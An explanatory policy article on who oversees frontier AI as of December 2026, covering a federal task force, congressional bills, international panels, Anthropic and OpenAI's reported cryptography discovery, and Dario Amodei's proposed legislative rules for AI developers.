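A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, which is due to report around the start of February 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

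Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They would need four more senators to get a bill past a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 more senators and 40 more representatives than they have. Wiblin sees signs of enough support to override a veto on protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress and mandating "kill switches". Stronger rules could get 60 votes in the Senate and still fall to a veto.

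### International bodies

Two international panels study the risks of AI, but neither prescribes policy. One is the group of experts who summarise the evidence in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals instead of representing their governments, and its annual reports must be relevant to policy.

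Keeping the panels out of politics makes some sense, because governments that disagree about regulation may still accept a shared account of the facts. But the panels have no inspectors and no right to see a company's records. If their members concluded that a company's next model was too dangerous to train, they could publish the evidence and hope that a government acted on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to accept them, but no agency does this for AI.

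### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a test of how these arrangements work when companies discover a danger before it has harmed anyone.

Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say they test for this ability to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

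Both companies told the U.S. government first. VandeHei reports that they, and to a lesser extent Google, began talking privately with the NSA and CAISI in the summer. The companies probably had no legal duty to report. A mathematical discovery does not injure anyone or deceive its developer, so it doesn't fit California's definition of an incident, and the federal review was voluntary. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly but are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't check.

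The administration then asked the companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the two companies' joint statement appears to confirm that they are still running tests. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may be true, but if the request had no legal force, the companies could decide for themselves whether to pause.

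Three American agencies (the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) concluded "in consultation with these technology companies" that the weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA (2026) told operators of sensitive government systems that the discoveries and quantum computing together were a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate, but a reader who saw only one could easily be misled.

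Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided a partial check. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. Countries without such a channel may have had to wait for the NSA's press release.

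In a separate case that week, Anthropic published research on newer cryptographic standards, which allowed independent experts to examine it. A group of cryptographers assessed the research, and five of them explained publicly why it was far from a practical attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Nobody can check the withheld discoveries that way. Secrecy is reasonable because publishing the methods could help attackers, but the public then has to trust the companies and the agencies they consulted.

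The government and the companies also decided together what to disclose and when. The NSA issued its warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, and the companies identified themselves three days later. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read once they are able to, so anyone who sent secrets over an affected system during the months of waiting may have exposed them without knowing it. An earlier warning might have reduced that risk but given attackers a head start.

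The organisations that use the affected cryptography now have to replace it. Their deadlines vary a lot, and only some are compulsory:

| Who must switch | By when | What requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for U.S. national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | Mandatory government standards |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 | The companies' own promise |
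| U.S. federal agencies | 2030 | An executive order, which moved the date forward from 2035 |
| British organisations, for their highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | NCSC advice |
| Large British organisations, for everything else | 2035 | NCSC advice |

The first and third deadlines existed before the December warning. Britain also kept its existing timetable. The NCSC advised a "measured approach" for most users and systems, though its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, insisted that the dates "aren't optional". Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported the American agencies' call for a faster switch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

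The two companies seem to have behaved responsibly, but the government depended on the companies to look for the weaknesses, report them, restrict access to them and decide whether to continue the research. If five companies could make a discovery like this, and each independently had a 90% chance of reporting it, there would be only a 59% chance that all five would. A law requiring companies to report dangerous discoveries would not guarantee that they did, but it would give a reluctant company a reason to comply, and its employees would have a clear breach to report if it didn't.

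### Should companies judge themselves?

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that made the discovery, thinks voluntary promises are not enough. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay appeared on 30 November, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposes five rules for legislation:

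1. Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
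5. If a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety, the government could block its training or use.

The first and fifth rules would cover models that a company never sells, which the Commission's market powers do not reach. Under the second, a company like OpenAI would no longer decide for itself whether its model is too dangerous. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary promises could endanger the public.

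Anthropic has started doing some of this itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. He has a reasonable excuse, since a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its place to competitors only a few months behind. But the difference also shows that a company may voluntarily do much less than its own chief executive thinks necessary.

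David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar argument in more detail. He said that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

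The concern about officials is fair. A regulator that could block training runs would have enormous power over a few companies, and might use it to punish the government's critics or reward its friends. It would also need experts, many of whom would come from those companies and might hope to return. The concern applies at least as much to the NSA's secret reviews, where outsiders are even less likely to notice favouritism.

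Regulatory capture is a weaker argument for leaving things as they are, because companies that regulate themselves already have the influence a captured regulator would give them. Amodei's plan would also make capture harder, because injured people could sue a company that had satisfied the regulator, and states could pass stricter laws if the federal rules proved too weak. Rules that covered only very large developers, as California's strictest ones do, would spare small startups. Competition would suffer later, if a startup grew large enough to challenge Anthropic or OpenAI and then had to pay for tests and evaluators that its rivals could more easily afford.

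Other critics think Amodei would let the companies decide too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei replies that a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and the world would lose its benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch had already complained that debates about controlling superintelligence neglect whether anyone should build it.

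The main attraction of a ban is that it would take that choice away from the companies. But someone would still have to determine, preferably before a model was finished, whether it was too powerful to control. That would require tests during training and evaluators with access to the companies, much as Amodei proposes. His critics could therefore support most of his rules and still reject his view that development should continue. They could also demand that the evaluators answer to the public and take no money from AI companies.

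Congress has not passed either plan. As of December 2026, the main duties stand as follows:

| Duty | Status | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Held | Large frontier developers, under California law and soon New York's |
| Report serious incidents | Held | Developers, under state and EU law, though the definitions differ |
| Get an independent audit | Held from 2028 | Large frontier developers, under Illinois law |
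| Decide whether a model is safe to release | Shared | Developers, the European Commission for its own market and, reportedly, the NSA |
| Assess the evidence for the world | Shared | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel |
| Report a dangerous discovery that has harmed nobody | Mostly unassigned | Developers, by choice |
| Stop a dangerous training run | Unassigned | Developers can, but no regulator has a clear public mandate to make them |
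| Act for the world when a risk crosses borders | Unassigned | Nobody |
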